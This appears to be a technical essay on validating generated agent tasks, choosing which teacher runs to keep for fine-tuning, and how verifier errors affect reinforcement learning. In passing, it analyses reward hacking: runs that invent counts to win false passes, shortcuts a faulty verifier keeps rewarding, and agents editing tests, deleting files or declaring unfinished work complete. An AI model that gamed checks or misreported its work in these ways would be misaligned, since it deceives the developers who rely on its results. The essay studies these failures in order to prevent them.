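| Sound task, run stops after creating an empty report | 0.5 | Reject | Reject | Admit | Admit |
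| Broken container in which the agent cannot write files | 0.25 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Admit |

The careful run on the flawed task and the half-finished run on the sound task earn the same reward, so no rule based only on the reward can tell them apart. Requiring full success rejects both tasks and loses the sound one, while the other three rules accept both and let in the flawed one.

Full success can also admit the flawed version, and every retry is one more chance for a careless run to get it admitted.

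The two most lenient rules give different results for the broken container. No agent could complete the task there, but the reward is still positive because the log stays unaltered when an agent cannot touch it.

### The case for accepting less

Full success is sometimes undefined. In a machine-learning research task, the solver tries to improve a model's score, and no score counts as complete. *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) generates such tasks, each with a dataset, a program that scores submissions and a working baseline for the solver to improve. To validate a task, GPT-5 attempts it once. If the run raises no error and the scoring program returns a finite number, the task is admitted. Otherwise, a model repairs or rewrites the code and GPT-5 tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

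GPT-5 does not have to beat the baseline at this stage. Submitting the baseline unchanged is the closest equivalent to doing nothing in such a task, so the rule is even more lenient than r > r₀. Of 914 candidates with a usable dataset, 555 passed. Cai and colleagues then ran GPT-5 up to 256 times on each accepted task, and the results show what stricter rules would have kept.

| Requirement | Tasks that meet it |
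|---|---|
| One run without error and with a finite score, at validation | 555 |
| At least one valid solution in the later runs | 483 |
| At least one improvement on the baseline in the later runs | 360 |
| Consistent improvement on the baseline | 175 |

Requiring an improvement over the baseline in the one validating run would have kept the 175 tasks on which GPT-5 improves consistently and some of the 185 on which it improves sometimes. The lenient rule kept all of these, plus 123 on which GPT-5 produced valid work that never beat the baseline. Those 123 may well be useful to a stronger model.

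The other 72 tasks are harder to defend. Cai and colleagues present them as evidence that the set reaches the limit of GPT-5's ability. But the solver starts with a baseline program, so a failure to submit anything that can be scored looks more like a fault in the task than a sign of difficulty. Cai and colleagues also report timeouts, unstable containers and contention for files during the large-scale runs. The set yielded about 34,000 trajectories, or about 61 per task, so for many tasks "never" is based on far fewer than 256 runs. A second validating run on another day could have helped find the unstable tasks with little extra effort.

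*CoEvolve* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explicitly states the most lenient rule. It trains agents that work through function calls, and every ten training steps a model writes new tasks aimed at whatever the agent has been getting wrong. Another agent attempts each task, given a proposed list of actions. *CoEvolve* accepts the task if this second agent completes it, or if the agent fails but the environment still returns a positive reward. If every success earns a positive reward, the rule is equivalent to accepting any task with reward r > 0.

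The argument for accepting any positive reward is that an agent may fail to complete a valid task. A positive reward suggests that the environment started, the actions had some effect and the scoring works. The new tasks target weaknesses, so requiring full success could remove the tasks most useful for training.

Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with and without validating the tasks. With validation, it scored 63.0% on a function-calling benchmark and 35.7% on AppWorld. Without validation, it scored 58.5% and 27.4%. This is good evidence for validating tasks, but it compares the lenient rule with no rule, so it doesn't show whether requiring full success would have done better or worse.

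CoEvolve can admit a task on partial reward, but in training a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. A task on which full success is impossible therefore never gives the model anything to learn from. Admitting tasks on partial reward is easier to justify when the training reward is also partial.

### What a threshold can and cannot do

A threshold makes most sense for verifiers with many checks. The median verifier in the last round of Li and colleagues contains 57 assertions. If each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting correct work, all 57 accept it with probability 0.99⁵⁷, or about 56%, so correct work would miss full reward on about 44% of tasks. A threshold of 0.9 would accept the work on nearly all of those tasks. With four checks, the same fault rate would deny correct work full reward on only 4% of tasks.

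A threshold can also allow for imprecise scoring. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) describes tool-use tasks with planned workflows, and removes an example if a run misses too many of the planned steps. A few missed steps are tolerable because an agent can often reach the goal another way.

*AgentEvolver* (2025) removes a task if its reference solution fails when executed. A model later scores the training runs, giving correct runs scores in a high range and incorrect runs scores in a low range. The score within each range depends on the run's efficiency and the errors along the way. A threshold between the two ranges separates successes from failures, whereas accepting any positive score would count many wrong attempts as successes.

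Most verifiers have no such gap, so the threshold is arbitrary. A threshold also treats all checks as interchangeable. In the log task, the run that stops after writing the header earns 0.75 without counting any lines, because three of the four checks cover preliminary steps and only the fourth tests the task itself. A builder who uses a threshold should give that check most of the weight or require it separately.

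If a lower threshold lets a task with one faulty check pass validation, the check is still faulty. If training then gives reward only for full success, even a careful solver can never earn it. It is better to repair or remove the check than to lower the threshold for the whole task.

### What a positive reward can consist of

The meaning of a positive reward depends on how the reward is calculated. *SynCo* trains a model on generated mathematics problems. A correct answer gets 1.0 in the prescribed format and 0.9 in any other, and a wrong answer gets 0. The training software adds 0.1 for any output that is not empty. A wrong answer therefore gets 0.1 in total, so a positive reward shows only that the model wrote something.

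The bonus is harmless in training, where the algorithm compares runs with each other and nearly all of them receive it. SynCo does not use this reward to admit problems, but a builder who used the logged totals that way would make mistakes whether the rule required full success or accepted any positive reward. If the bonus is simply added, a correct answer totals 1.1 in the right format and exactly 1 in the wrong format, so requiring r = 1 would reject the better answer. An admission rule should use the verifier's result before any bonus is added.

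Rewards can also be too easy to earn. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built 1,877 tasks in which a model diagnoses a failed training job from its settings and logs. The answer names the fault, gives some computed quantities and corrects the settings, and the grader gives partial credit for each. In an early version, a program that matched keywords scored 1.000 because the prompts leaked the answers. After repairs, the program still scored 0.296. An untrained 3-billion-parameter model averaged barely more, between 0.31 and 0.34 depending on the set of tasks.

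An empty answer presumably earns no reward on these tasks, so even requiring r > r₀ would accept the keyword program's results. Where a crude strategy is easy to write, its reward is a better threshold than the reward for doing nothing.

### Subtracting the do-nothing reward

A builder who accepts partial rewards should first measure r₀ and convert each reward into

g = (r − r₀) / (1 − r₀),

which is the share of the available improvement that the run achieved. Doing nothing gives g = 0 and full success gives g = 1.

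The conversion can reverse the order of two runs. Suppose a software task has 20 equally weighted tests, of which 16 protect existing behaviour and already pass in the untouched project. Doing nothing earns 0.8, so a threshold of 0.6 would admit the task even if the run did no work. A run that passes two of the other four tests and breaks nothing earns 0.9, which gives g = 0.5. In the log task, a reward of 0.75 gives g = 0.67. The log run has the lower reward but earned a larger share of the reward available beyond doing nothing.

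If some checks are flaky, r₀ varies between runs. For example, if one check passes half the time whatever the agent does, a run that achieves nothing has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of beating a single do-nothing run. The builder can guard against this by repeating the do-nothing run and subtracting the highest reward from those runs.

Subtraction does not deal with damage. A run that writes a perfect report and deletes most of the log also earns 0.75 and gets g = 0.67. Preservation should instead be a condition for any reward, as suggested earlier for the log task. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* uses a reward of this form, in which a run that does something forbidden, such as rebooting the system, earns 0. Any other run earns the average of the fraction of subgoals it completed and the fraction of required exchanges with the user it carried out, so avoiding forbidden actions earns nothing by itself.

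Subtraction also doesn't turn partial rewards into success rates. To decide how to rewrite a task, Wu and colleagues average the current model's rewards on it, counting partial rewards proportionally, and aim for an average near 0.5. Suppose every solver of the flawed log task is careful and earns 0.75. That average is above the target, so the method would make the task harder, although nobody has completed it. Subtraction lowers the average to 0.67, which would still make the task harder. Counting only full successes gives an average of 0, and the method would simplify the task instead. To judge difficulty, a builder should track the rate of full success and the average partial reward separately.

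### Requiring every check to have been passed

The total reward does not show which checks have been passed, so a builder should record the result of each check in each run and require that every check has passed in at least one run. If no run reaches full reward, these records show which checks, if any, no run has passed. In the log task, both the careful run and the half-finished run leave only the check on the counts unpassed, so the builder can give the task more attempts and see whether any of them passes that check.

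Some run of the sound version will eventually get the counts right, though it may misspell the header, whereas only runs that count the INFO message pass the check in the flawed version. Before admitting the task, the builder should therefore read the first run to pass a check that earlier runs kept failing.

Running the same solver again may not show whether a check is faulty. Sagtani and Garg fine-tuned their 3-billion-parameter model on correct answers and ran it three times on each of 200 hard tasks. It fell short of full reward on 160 of them, and on 95 of those (59%) all three runs earned the same score. Sagtani and Garg conclude that the model mostly misses the same part of a task in the same way each time. Their grader recomputes the correct values itself, so the checks the model failed were probably fair. If one model never passes a check, the builder should try a different model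 or a person before blaming the verifier.

Checks can also conflict, so passing each one in some state doesn't show that a single state can pass them all. Suppose the header check requires the first line of report.csv to be date,errors, while the check on the counts doesn't skip that line and requires every line to begin with a date. A report with a header can pass the first check and a report without one can pass the second, but no report can pass both and earn full reward. Only a single state with a reward of 1 rules out such conflicts.

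If a reference solution exists, the builder should require it to earn the full reward of 1 and use solvers' partial rewards only as information about difficulty and possible faults. If none exists, the builder can provisionally accept a task when some run earns more than the do-nothing run and each check has been passed in at least one run. The task stays provisional until a run completes it.

A builder can keep unsolved tasks without producing more like them. *More* (2026) describes a system in which a model proposes programming tasks and a solver attempts each one eight times. Every valid proposal stays in the pool, but the proposing model receives no reward for a task if all eight attempts fail. It receives 0.875 if one attempt succeeds, and less as more of them do. Keeping unsolved tasks is fairly safe in this system for some kinds of task. When the solver has to predict a program's output,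 the expected answer comes from running the program, so an answer that earns full reward exists even if no solver finds it.

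## Whether to keep failed runs as training examples

In supervised fine-tuning, a *student* model learns to imitate runs made by a capable *teacher* model. Keeping only the teacher's successful runs can discard most of the material. Pan and colleagues ran their teacher 14,040 times, and 5,004 of the runs (36%) passed all tests. A model then reviewed those runs for shortcuts, which left 3,221. Cheng and colleagues instead trained on all 5,723 of their runs, although only about 2,300 had succeeded.

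Both groups fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and tested it on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The model scored 31.8% with the strict selection and 31.5% with the mixed set, so a student can reach this level under either policy. The teachers and training tasks also differed, so the similar scores do not show that the choice is unimportant.

### Separating quality from quantity

Dropping failed runs raises the share of good examples but shrinks the training set, so comparing training on successful runs with training on all runs mixes the two effects. A *size-matched* design separates them by adding a third training set. Suppose a developer has 6,000 runs, of which 2,040 pass every check.

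| Training set | Runs | Fully passing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 2,040 | 2,040 |
| Random mix of the same size | 2,040 | about 690 |
| Everything | 6,000 | 2,040 |

The first two sets are the same size but differ in quality, and the last two have the same share of passing runs but differ in size. The developer trains the same model on each set with the same settings and compares the scores.

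Cheng and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind and added a version in which training made the student less likely to repeat the steps of failed runs.

| Training set | Runs | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 2,300 | 10.1% | 15.7% |
| Mix of the same size | 2,300 | 12.4% | 18.0% |
| Everything | 5,700 | 15.7% | 21.3% |
| Everything, with failed runs penalised | 5,700 | 9.0% | 14.6% |

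Both models score 5.6 points lower when trained only on successful runs than when trained on all runs. Of that drop, 3.3 points come from having fewer runs and 2.3 from having no failed runs.

However, a gap of 2.3 points on 89 tasks is only two tasks. With three attempts per task, the mixed set led by three tasks for the 8B model and two for the 14B model. Such gaps can easily arise by chance. In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested each model six times on an updated version of the same benchmark, and a single model's scores typically varied by 2 to 4 points. The agreement between the 8B and 14B models adds a little confidence, but less than two independent experiments would, because an unusual sample of training runs would affect both.

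A developer can estimate how much testing a firmer answer needs. If a model's score has a standard deviation of 2.5 points between evaluations, it takes about 13 evaluations of each model for a 2-point gap to be twice its standard error. Repeated evaluations do not show how much the score would change if the developer trained the model again, so each set needs more than one training run.

A training set of successful runs and a training set of failed runs can be the same size and still differ in difficulty, because successes come disproportionately from easy tasks. The developer can remove this difference by using only tasks with at least one success and one failure, and putting one successful run from each task in the first set and one failed run in the second. Failed runs are often longer, so the developer should also match the total amount of text in the two sets.

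### Line overlap in place of tests

*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) compared sets of equal size on a larger benchmark, but had no tests to identify failed runs. Its method first gives the teacher a random function from a software project and a vague statement that the function has some type of bug. The teacher looks for something to improve and produces a code change, or patch, P₁. It then describes the change in the style of a programmer's proposal. In a second run, the teacher tries to reproduce the change from only the description and the original project, which gives a second patch, P₂.

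The score is the share of the first patch's changed lines that also appear in the second:

r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|.

If the first patch changes four lines and the second contains three of them, r = 0.75. Extra lines in the second patch do not lower the score. A score of r = 1 does not mean the change is correct, because nobody tested the first patch either.

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on second runs selected with different minimum values of r, from 0 to 1. At every training set size up to 7,400 runs, the models scored about the same on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Scores differed by at most 2.9 points across the minimum values, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.066).

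Shen and colleagues evaluated each model only three times in that test, but they estimate that detecting a 1-point difference takes about 15 evaluations per model. Their result therefore makes a large benefit from strict selection unlikely, but cannot exclude a benefit of a point or two.

A run can also succeed despite low overlap with the reference. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a fix to the plotting library matplotlib that passed the tests although its text similarity to the reference was only 0.468. Shen and colleagues found that average overlap closely followed the test pass rate across 1,036 evaluations of many models, but a measure can rank models well by their averages and still be unreliable for single runs.

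Shen and colleagues suggest that even an incorrect run teaches useful skills, such as finding the relevant code and turning an intention into an edit. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. Removing the teacher's written reasoning from 4,200 runs, leaving only its actions, lowered the student's score from 41.0% to 23.0%. The student evidently gained much more from the teacher's way of working than from any choice of threshold. They expect correctness to matter more once a student has learned those skills.

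### Unfinished runs

The largest reported loss from filtering comes from *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, NVIDIA's paper on the Nemotron-Terminal models. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on runs from generated terminal tasks and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Runs kept | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 264,207 | 12.4% ± 2.3 |
| Complete runs only | 104,603 | 6.7% ± 2.2 |
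| Successful runs only | 83,448 | 5.1% ± 2.1 |

The gap between the first and last rows is about three times the margin on either score, so it is probably real. But the sets differ greatly in size, and the experiment did not include a random mix of 83,448 runs for comparison.

Most of the discarded runs were incomplete. If all the successful runs were complete, only about 21,000 complete runs failed the tests. Removing these lowered the score from 6.7% to 5.1%, which is within the noise. The large drop came from removing the 160,000 incomplete runs.

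Quantity alone does not easily explain that drop. The researchers also trained a model on 139,841 unfiltered runs from one of their two kinds of generated task, and it scored 12.4%, the same as the model trained on the full set. That was only a third more runs than in the set of complete runs, but the score was almost twice as high. The filter may have removed many runs from the more useful kind of task, in which case the drop came from a change in the mix of tasks.

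In the same paper, removing incomplete runs from a second collection had no clear effect on scores. This collection was adapted from existing problems in mathematics, coding and software repair. Discarding 13% of its 226,313 runs changed the score from 9.7% to 8.1%. In the coding part, discarding 37% of the runs changed the score from 6.3% to 6.1%. The adapted tasks had no tests, so the researchers could not compare successful and failed runs on them.

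Other developers remove all unfinished runs. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026), a collection of runs on software tasks, excludes every run that reached the step limit or ended prematurely, even if its patch solved the problem. This is meant to keep the student model from learning undesirable habits, which a run that continues aimlessly until the limit may well teach.

How much of a run is missing seems to matter. Many of Shen and colleagues' runs were too long for the student's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so the researchers cut off the ends. They trained on three sets of 3,000 runs each. The runs that fitted completely gave 40.6%, those that lost only a small part gave 43.0%, and a random selection of shortened runs gave 37.5%. The last steps often just submit the finished work, so losing them does little harm. A run that loses half its steps may contain the exploration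 but none of the repair.

### Evidence for filtering

Wu and colleagues tested filtering on a stronger student, Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 46.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 before training. They built easier tasks, in which the agent works in a single project, and harder tasks, in which it has to change one project using a second, read-only project as a reference, for example to transfer a feature. An agent wrote the tests for each task, and the teacher attempted the task.

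| Kind of task | Runs kept | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | All | 35,100 | 56.0% |
| One project | Successful | 25,400 | 56.4% |
| Two projects | All | 7,100 | 53.2% |
| Two projects | Successful | 3,500 | 55.4% |

Filtering made no visible difference on the easier tasks. On the harder ones, it raised the score by 2.2 points while halving the data. Each score is an average of six evaluations with a spread of 2 to 3 points. If that spread is a standard deviation, the 2.2-point gain is about 1.6 times its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

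The filtered sets are smaller, so if more data helps, the comparison is biased against filtering, and a size-matched comparison might have shown a larger gain. Difficulty itself may not explain the different results. The teacher solved 72.3% of the easier tasks and 49.2% of the harder ones, so failed runs made up 28% of the first unfiltered set and 51% of the second. Even if each failed run did the same harm, the total effect would be larger in the second set.

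Zeng and colleagues have the clearest result in favour of selection. They collected 16,000 runs on software tasks in a bare Linux container, without the libraries and test programs that each project needs. To select among them, they trained a model to score patches without running any code. The model takes the issue, a reference fix and the patch, and generates two to four questions, such as whether the change affects other parts of the program. Helper agents search the project for answers, and the model then gives the patch a score between 0 and 1. The researchers kept the 4,000 highest-scoring runs.

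| Training data for Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| All 16,000 runs | 58.8% | 41.3% | 31.9% |
| Random 4,000 | 58.2% | 44.3% | 32.0% |
| Selected 4,000 | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| 4,000 from full project environments | 60.0% | 48.3% | 33.9% |

Training on all 16,000 runs did not improve the student on any benchmark. Training on the selected runs beat training on an equal number of randomly chosen runs by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, or 12 of its 500 tasks, and by 3.4 and 3.3 points on the other two benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues do not report the spread of these scores, but the advantage appears on all three benchmarks.

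The selected runs were not all correct. On the researchers' own tests, their judging model ranked a correct patch above a wrong one about 81% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and 72% of the time for a set covering several languages. It may also have given its highest scores to easy issues with short, obvious fixes. Selection helped in the experiment, but the gain may come partly from clearer examples as well as correct ones. Unfiltered data may also have done worse than usual, because the agents lacked the software they needed to test their fixes.

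In Pan and colleagues' experiment, a full reward was not enough to make a run a good training example. Qwen3-32B scored 28.5% after training on the 5,004 runs that passed the tests and 31.8% after training on the 3,221 that also passed the model's review, averaged over three evaluations. The difference is about three tasks. Pan and colleagues did not train on the failed runs, so this result supports reviewing successes but does not show whether failures would have helped. Such a review could also catch some of the wrong fixes that Rajan found among passing runs.

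### Why failed runs can help

Some failed runs may be good examples with the wrong label. To test this, Cheng and colleagues gave four models the instructions and trajectories of 300 failed runs and asked whether the agent had completed the task. By majority vote, the agent had succeeded in 67.7% of the runs, with individual models' figures ranging from 63.3% to 70.3%.

If that estimate is right, about 2,300 of the 3,400 failed runs in the set were complete, as many as the verifier accepted. Keeping only successes would then have discarded half of the correct runs. However, the models may have accepted some incomplete runs, because they judged the record of the run, and an agent's confident final message can persuade a reader that the work is finished. When Pan and colleagues examined 146 failures of their own trained models, the agent had declared the task complete in 80% of them. Cheng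 and colleagues also report no matching test of how often the judges accept runs known to be wrong.

False fails can make a filter keep bad runs and discard good ones. In the log task with the miscounted INFO message, only careless runs earn full reward, so a developer who keeps only full successes trains the student on careless work. The Nemotron-Terminal tasks had no reference solutions, so nobody had confirmed that correct work could pass their tests. False fails may therefore explain part of the loss from filtering there.

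A direct test would have reviewers separate the failed runs they consider complete from those they consider incomplete, then train one model on each group, using the same number of runs. If false fails are the main explanation, the model trained on the complete runs should do much better.

A failed run could teach the student how to recover from errors if the agent corrected some mistakes before failing for another reason. But successful runs also contain corrections, and a failed run may contain no successful recovery. Imitating such a run can teach the student to repeat useless actions. Cheng and colleagues describe a run in which their trained 32-billion-parameter model noticed that its terminal was stuck, then repeated the same ineffective key presses until time ran out.

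Wu and colleagues generated sessions in which a simulated user makes a series of requests and complains when the tests for a request fail. If the agent then repairs the fault, both the failure and the repair stay in the training data. If a session ends in several failed rounds, the researchers cut those rounds off and keep the session only if at least two rounds passed. Of the 3,079 sessions they kept, 69.6% contain a failure that the agent later repaired.

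Adding these sessions to the single-project runs raised the student's average share of passed checks from 71.9% to 76.9% on a benchmark with successive requests. With sessions generated without tests after each round, the share was 73.2%. The tests evidently made the sessions more useful, but no version left out the repaired failures, so it is unknown how much those failures contributed.

Failed runs come more often from difficult tasks, so removing them makes the training set easier. In Wu and colleagues' data, the harder, two-project tasks made up 17% of all single-request runs but only 12% of the successful ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that their slightly shortened runs gave good results for a similar reason. Those runs were longer than the ones that fitted completely and probably came from harder tasks.

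If failures help because of the tasks they come from, successful runs on the same tasks should help more. The closest evidence again comes from Wu and colleagues, who took 35,800 public trajectories, rebuilt the projects in which the agents had worked, and had a stronger teacher attempt the same tasks. Training on the original trajectories lowered the student's average score from 47.0% to 36.7%, while training on the same number of the teacher's runs, not filtered by test results, raised it to 52.1%. That 15-point difference is several times the effect of any filter they tested, although some of it may come from the new runs all having a single, consistent teacher.

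Keeping failed runs may help because it leaves more training data, even if many of the runs are poor. Cheng and colleagues found that more than half of the loss from filtering disappears when the filtered and unfiltered sets are the same size, which supports this explanation. However, Zeng and colleagues found that 16,000 unfiltered runs were no better overall than a random 4,000.

Differences in the added runs may explain some of this disagreement. Wu and colleagues doubled a set of 17,600 runs in three ways. Adding new projects raised the score from 53.2% to 56.0%, while adding a second task in each project or a second solution to each task raised it by less than a point. Scores varied by 2 to 4 points between evaluations, so the ranking of the three methods is uncertain. If it holds, a failed run is more useful when it is the only example of its task than when the set already contains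 a successful run of that task.

The student's starting level fits the results at least as well.

| Student | Score before training | Effect of removing failed or low-scoring runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | About 2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Worse in both experiments, with less data |
| Qwen3-32B | 24% on SWE-bench Verified | No clear difference at equal size, judged by line overlap |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | No clear difference on easier tasks, perhaps better on harder ones |
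| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% on SWE-bench Verified | Better than a random set of equal size |

A student model that can hardly use a terminal can learn a lot from almost any run, including how to format commands and read their output. Bad runs can make a student worse if it already solves half the tasks, since it already has these skills. This pattern is only a hypothesis, because the benchmarks, teachers and verifiers also differ from row to row.

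### Training on part of a run

A developer does not have to accept or reject a run as a whole. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to predict each step that the teacher took, given everything that came before it. The quantity that training minimises can be written as

L = −Σ wₜ log p(aₜ | hₜ),

where aₜ is the teacher's step number t, hₜ is the record up to that point, and wₜ is the weight of the step. Ordinary training gives every step a weight of 1. Dropping a run sets all its weights to 0. *Masking* sets only the weights of the bad steps to 0, so that the student sees them in the record but does not learn to produce them.

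Suppose an agent fails the log task as follows. It looks at the first lines of the file, counts every line containing ERROR, notices that one is an INFO message, and corrects the count. It then deletes app.log to tidy up and declares the job finished. The developer can mask the wrong count, the deletion and the final declaration. The student still learns to inspect the file and correct the mistake, and the correction makes sense because the wrong count remains in the record.

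Penalising a whole failed run means giving every step in it a negative weight. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, both models solved one fewer task when trained with this penalty than when trained on successes alone. They explain that most steps in a failed run are correct, so the penalty discourages good steps along with bad ones.

Masking depends on finding the bad steps, which can be difficult. A test failure or error message may appear long after the step that caused it. If the agent misreads the instruction at the start and then carries out the wrong plan flawlessly, there is no single bad command to mask. Shen and colleagues mention that SWE-Lego's training method combines error masking with ordering tasks by difficulty and reaches strong results. Because the two techniques are used together, those results do not show how much masking contributes.

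*Relabelling* is useful when the steps are fine but the label is wrong. For a false fail, the developer repairs the verifier and reruns it on the container's final state. This requires no new agent run if the developer saved that state.

The developer can also change the instruction to describe what the agent did. A careless run on the log task becomes correct if the new instruction asks for every line containing the word ERROR, whatever its severity. Similarly, in SERA the teacher describes a finished change, and that description becomes the next task. The new instruction has to cover the whole result, including any damage the agent did, so rewriting the instruction for a run that deleted the log would give the student an example of a pointless task.

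### What to do in each case

The reason for a failure should decide what happens to the run.

| Case | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The container crashed or the connection broke | Discard the run and repeat it |
| The result is correct but the verifier rejects it | Repair the verifier, score the result again and keep the run |
| The agent made a mistake, repaired it and succeeded | Keep the run, and mask the mistake if it is easy to find |
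| The run starts well and ends badly | Cut off the bad ending or mask it |
| The agent edited the tests or invented a result | Discard the run |
| The teacher never succeeds on the task | Try a stronger teacher or more attempts before using a failure |

Running the teacher on a task until it succeeds is often affordable. At the 7 cents per run that Cheng and colleagues paid, a task that the teacher solves 20% of the time needs five attempts on average, or 35 cents, for one success. At a success rate of 2%, one success costs $3.50 on average, and a stronger teacher may be cheaper.

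Giving the teacher hints can also produce more successful runs. On a sample of 500 tasks, Cheng and colleagues' teacher succeeded on 39.6% with step-by-step guidance and 27.6% without it. They removed the guidance from the record before training because the student would not have it later. Leaving it in lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 15.7% to 13.5%.

When the student model is weak and the training set is small, the evidence favours keeping most failed runs after removing crashes, tampering and endless repetition, especially if the verifiers may be unreliable and the failures cover tasks with no successful run. For a strong student, the better default is to keep only successful runs that have passed a further review. If the developer has enough runs for either policy, it is worth training the intended student on sets of equal size from each and comparing the results, because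 no published comparison covers every combination of teacher, student and verifier.

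## What flawed tasks do to reinforcement learning

A developer who fine-tunes on recorded runs can inspect them before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the verifier scores the model's runs during training, so a wrong score can change the model before anyone has looked at the run. The damage depends on how often the verifier is wrong, and even more on whether it keeps rewarding the same mistake.

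### How one wrong reward moves the model

Most of the experiments below use *group-relative training*, in which the software scores each run against the model's other runs on the same task. It turns each reward into an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s,

where rᵢ is the reward of run i, m is the mean reward of the group and s is its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in that run, and a negative one makes it less likely. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push.

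If the verifier for the log task returns only 0 or 1, and checks the header and the number of rows but not the counts, a run that fills the report with invented counts gets a false pass. The table shows what happens in groups of eight runs. The third row assumes a different fault, a flaky check that fails one correct run.

| Group of eight | Mean reward | Advantage of each passing run | Advantage of each failing run |
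|---|---|---|---|
| Two right runs and one false pass | 0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One false pass and no right run | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Eight right runs, one of them a false fail | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| No run passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If two runs are correct and a third passes falsely, training reinforces all three equally. The model learns to invent counts, but two-thirds of the reinforcement goes to counting properly. If no run is correct, the false pass gets all the reinforcement, and is reinforced twice as strongly. In general, when k of n runs pass, each passing run has an advantage of √((n − k)/k), so a pass has more effect when passes are rare. False passes are therefore most harmful on tasks the model can't yet do and, by symmetry, false fails are most harmful on tasks it has nearly mastered.

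Partial rewards do not necessarily reduce these effects. In the version of the task whose stored counts wrongly include an INFO message, careful runs earn 0.75 and careless ones earn 1. If six runs are careful and two are careless, the careless ones have an advantage of +1.73 and the careful ones −0.58. The advantages would be the same if the careful runs had earned 0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Some training methods leave out this division, so their advantages are proportional to the 0.25 difference in reward.

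When all eight runs earn 0, the model learns nothing from them, but the developer has still paid for them. Some methods discard groups with equal rewards and concentrate on the others, which does not recover the cost of the discarded runs. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of $2,400 of computing per task. At that rate, a set of 1,000 tasks would waste $240,000 if 100 of them were impossible or had a verifier that accepts everything.

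### Why independent errors mostly slow learning

Suppose the verifier errs at random. It accepts each wrong result with probability α, the false-pass rate, and rejects each right result with probability β, the false-fail rate. A right result then earns 1 − β on average and a wrong one earns α. The gap between them is

J = (1 − β) − α = 1 − α − β.

If α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, right results earn an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, so J, the difference, is 0.7. Any single group may push the model the wrong way, but over many groups the average push is toward right results as long as J is positive.

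Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means for group-relative training. The division by the standard deviation turns the average difference in advantage into J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If w is the share of the model's results that are wrong, it changes over time as

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. With J above 0, the share of wrong results falls towards zero, and with J below 0 it rises until nearly all results are wrong. At J = 0, the rewards carry no information and the model drifts.

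Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks and adding random errors to the rewards. Its accuracy on unseen problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as the equation predicts. They say that when J is positive, the errors change how fast the model learns but not the accuracy it finally reaches.

The equation also shows how much slower learning becomes. The table gives the learning speed, calculated from J/σ, as a percentage of the speed with a perfect verifier.

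| Random errors | Model right 10% of the time | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% false passes | 53% | 82% | 88% |
| 20% false fails | 88% | 82% | 53% |
| 20% of each | 41% | 60% | 41% |

As in the groups of eight, false passes do the most harm on hard tasks, and false fails do the most harm on easy ones. False fails also make the last stage of learning much longer. Without them, the share of wrong results eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the length of training. With them, it falls only in proportion to 1/t. To cut the remaining wrong results to a tenth, a developer must train about three times as long without false fails and ten times as long with them. If training stops on a fixed budget, this slowdown can look like a permanent loss.

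A positive J, however large, does not help if the model never produces a correct result, because training then has none to reinforce.

### Why repeated errors are different

Flaky tests come closest to producing independent errors, while most other flaws in generated tasks produce the same error repeatedly. For example, a verifier that does not check counts accepts invented ones every time, and a model can learn to rely on that.

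Two verifiers that each initially accept 2% of wrong results can affect training very differently, even though both start with J = 0.98, which looks nearly perfect. If the false passes are random, every kind of wrong result earns an average reward of 0.02, too little to make any of them worth repeating. If they all come from one particular shortcut, that shortcut earns a reward of 1 every time, so the model uses it more often and the false-pass rate rises during training.

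The training algorithm rewards a shortcut that always passes as much as a correct solution. Suppose that 10% of the model's runs do the job properly, 2% use the shortcut and the rest fail. In a simple model of selection, training increases both kinds of passing run by the same factor, so the trained model ends up with five proper runs for every shortcut. On a hard task, where 2% of runs might start out proper and 10% use the shortcut, it ends up with five shortcuts for every proper run. Rad and colleagues' analysis instead predicts that the most common of several equally rewarded solutions eventually displaces the others.

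*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated errors directly. The researchers trained two models, of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because the correct answers are easy to compute, they could build particular errors into the verifier and still track how often the models were actually correct. With a perfect verifier, the models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

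| Error built into the verifier | What happened to real accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers written in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower learning, but still improving |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stopped improving below the normal level |
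| Accepts any answer containing the word "Certainly" | Stopped improving below the normal level |
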